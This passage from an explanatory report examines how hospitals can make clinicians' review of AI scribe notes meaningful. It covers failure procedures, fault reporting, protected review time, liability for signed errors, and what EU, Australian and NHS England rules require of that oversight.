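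**A written procedure for failures** tells staff what to do when the tool is down or seems wrong. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* advises hospitals to agree service levels with suppliers and gives 99.9% availability as an example, which would still allow nearly nine hours of downtime a year. A useful procedure would name the person who can suspend the tool and explain how to write notes without it. It would also say what to do with the drafts that pile up, so that nobody approves them all at once. Koppel and colleagues recommended a policy for when scanning isn't possible, but they didn't measure its effect.

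**Fault reports need an answer** because people stop sending them if nothing happens. Staff in the London study lacked confidence in raising concerns about inadequate technology, and said a nurse with several patients couldn't be expected to sort out software and hardware. On the ward where scanning improved, senior nurses discussed these problems with staff and tried to resolve them. This is encouraging, but the campaign also included feedback and a competition, which may have contributed to the improvement. A deployer could start by promising a reply within a week that says who is dealing with the fault, or why nobody will fix it. The supplier has to cooperate too, so Koppel and colleagues advise hospitals to negotiate contracts that oblige vendors to fix technical problems behind invalid alerts.

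**Protected time for review** means scheduling time for the check and keeping appointments out of it. Time is probably necessary for a good check but doesn't guarantee one, and the evidence is indirect and mixed. People in the flight simulation monitored well when they had nothing else to do, but the doctors who reviewed AI replies to patients also had no other task and still missed most of the errors.

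Hospitals may also reserve the time a scribe saves for other purposes. NHS England cites City Health Care Partnership, a healthcare provider that set this time aside for staff education and training. That may be a good use of it, but it doesn't give staff more time to read each note.

### Who is responsible for an error that a doctor signed?

If a doctor signs a note containing the AI scribe's mistake, the hospital can blame the doctor for not catching it or the developer for a tool that made it. American and European regulators and the World Health Organization all recommend having doctors approve AI output. In the BMJ article *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) argue that relying on this approval shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. They object that it assumes doctors can care for patients while reliably catching the errors of complex systems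 they can't see into.

In the article's example, a doctor examines a patient's thyroid lump and judges it a harmless cyst, but an AI tool marks it as highly suspicious. Accepting the AI's rating could lead to unnecessary and harmful care. Rejecting it means documenting and justifying the decision, reassuring the patient, and risking liability if the lump turns out to be cancer. So even a doctor who is fairly sure the AI is wrong has reasons to go along with it.

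HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026) summarises a Lancet article in which Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce human review to cursory approval. They say this reassures people but does little to protect patients.

The opposing view is that professionals must answer for what they sign. Bala (2026) argues in *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?* that an AI scribe is a drafting tool and that a signature still means a physician has read the note and stands behind it. If the doctor weren't responsible, patients couldn't be sure that anyone who was in the room had confirmed the record. Bala is an analyst who writes through a medical billing company, but the argument doesn't depend on that affiliation.

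The two sides partly agree, because Bala also blames schedules planned as if the AI were right and productivity targets that count the saved minutes twice. They disagree about whether doctors can catch the errors if they have the time. If they can, hospitals should provide the time and hold doctors responsible for what they sign. If doctors miss most serious errors even in good conditions, as they did in the experiment with replies to patients, a signature mainly determines who is blamed. Protecting patients would then depend more on developers reducing the tool's errors and on hospitals limiting where they use it.

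Some people want less human review. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* describes an argument by the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel and others that AI could outperform both doctors and doctors using AI, so keeping a human in the loop may make care worse. In a survey cited in the same article, 99% of physicians said they should keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations. The survey measured doctors' preferences, so it doesn't settle who makes better decisions. The argument for less review is also more about diagnosis and treatment than about notes. A doctor checking a note heard the conversation and may know that the scribe misheard it.

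It would be fair to hold doctors responsible for what they sign only if the hospital has made a real review possible. That requires, among other things, time to assess the output and authority to challenge it, which doctors can't create alone. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* includes both among its conditions.

English hospitals may be liable whatever the doctor signed. NHS England warns that if no specific party is found liable, or a supplier doesn't take full responsibility, the hospital trust may face the claim because it can't delegate its duty of care. There is little case law on this, so it advises trusts to set out the supplier's share of liability in the contract.

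### What the rules require

Rules on human oversight can require a deployer to have a reviewer, or to have evidence that the reviewer examines the output. The EU's AI Act mostly requires deployers to have a reviewer. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by helping them stay aware of automation bias. Article 26, as enacted in 2024, requires deployers to monitor the system, keep any logs they control for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

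A deployer could do all this without finding out whether its reviewers catch errors. The logs may record what the system did and when, but Article 26 doesn't require the deployer to test the review itself. Article 14 has a stricter rule for AI that identifies people remotely, for example by their faces. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The system must log who they were, but like nurses' double signatures, that record doesn't prove that both people did the check.

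These duties don't apply yet. An amending law, described in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. According to the law firm VdA, they will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to high-risk AI built into products from 2 August 2028. An AI scribe that only drafts notes may not count as high-risk.

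The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Safety Scenario* (2025) tells clinicians to review everything an AI scribe produces, ideally at the end of the appointment, and leaves them responsible for its accuracy. It also recommends noting good and bad examples to discuss with colleagues, reporting incidents and regularly reviewing the scribe's performance. These steps could reveal a faulty scribe, but the document doesn't recommend recording or testing the clinician's review. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA warning around digital scribe safety* reports that Australia's health department has also said quality assurance relies on clinicians reviewing the output.

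NHS England's adoption guidance calls for hospitals to conduct ongoing audits of clinical documentation, keep records on human oversight, and collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. An audit that compares signed notes with recordings would show how many errors doctors missed. But the guidance doesn't specify that comparison or say how many notes to check, so a hospital could audit its notes for completeness without checking their accuracy.

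NHS England's separate information governance guidance, *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, makes users accountable and requires them to check the output every time, soon enough for a meaningful review. Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) notes that translated conversations may need extra checks. The guidance calls for audits of users' checks only "where needed". It also suggests ending each letter with a line saying a professional has reviewed it. If a hospital puts that line in its template, it will also appear on letters no one has checked.

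The same guidance allows a hospital to delete the recording and transcript once a professional has signed the summary off as accurate. A doctor who signs without reading could therefore cause the hospital to delete the best evidence of errors in the note. California's law on police reports is better because it requires agencies to keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the report. NHS England lets hospitals keep recordings longer to monitor a scribe's safety and accuracy, so a hospital could keep a random sample until someone has compared it with the signed notes. The hospital would have to change what doctors tell patients, because the suggested wording has them promise that the recording will be deleted once they have checked the notes.
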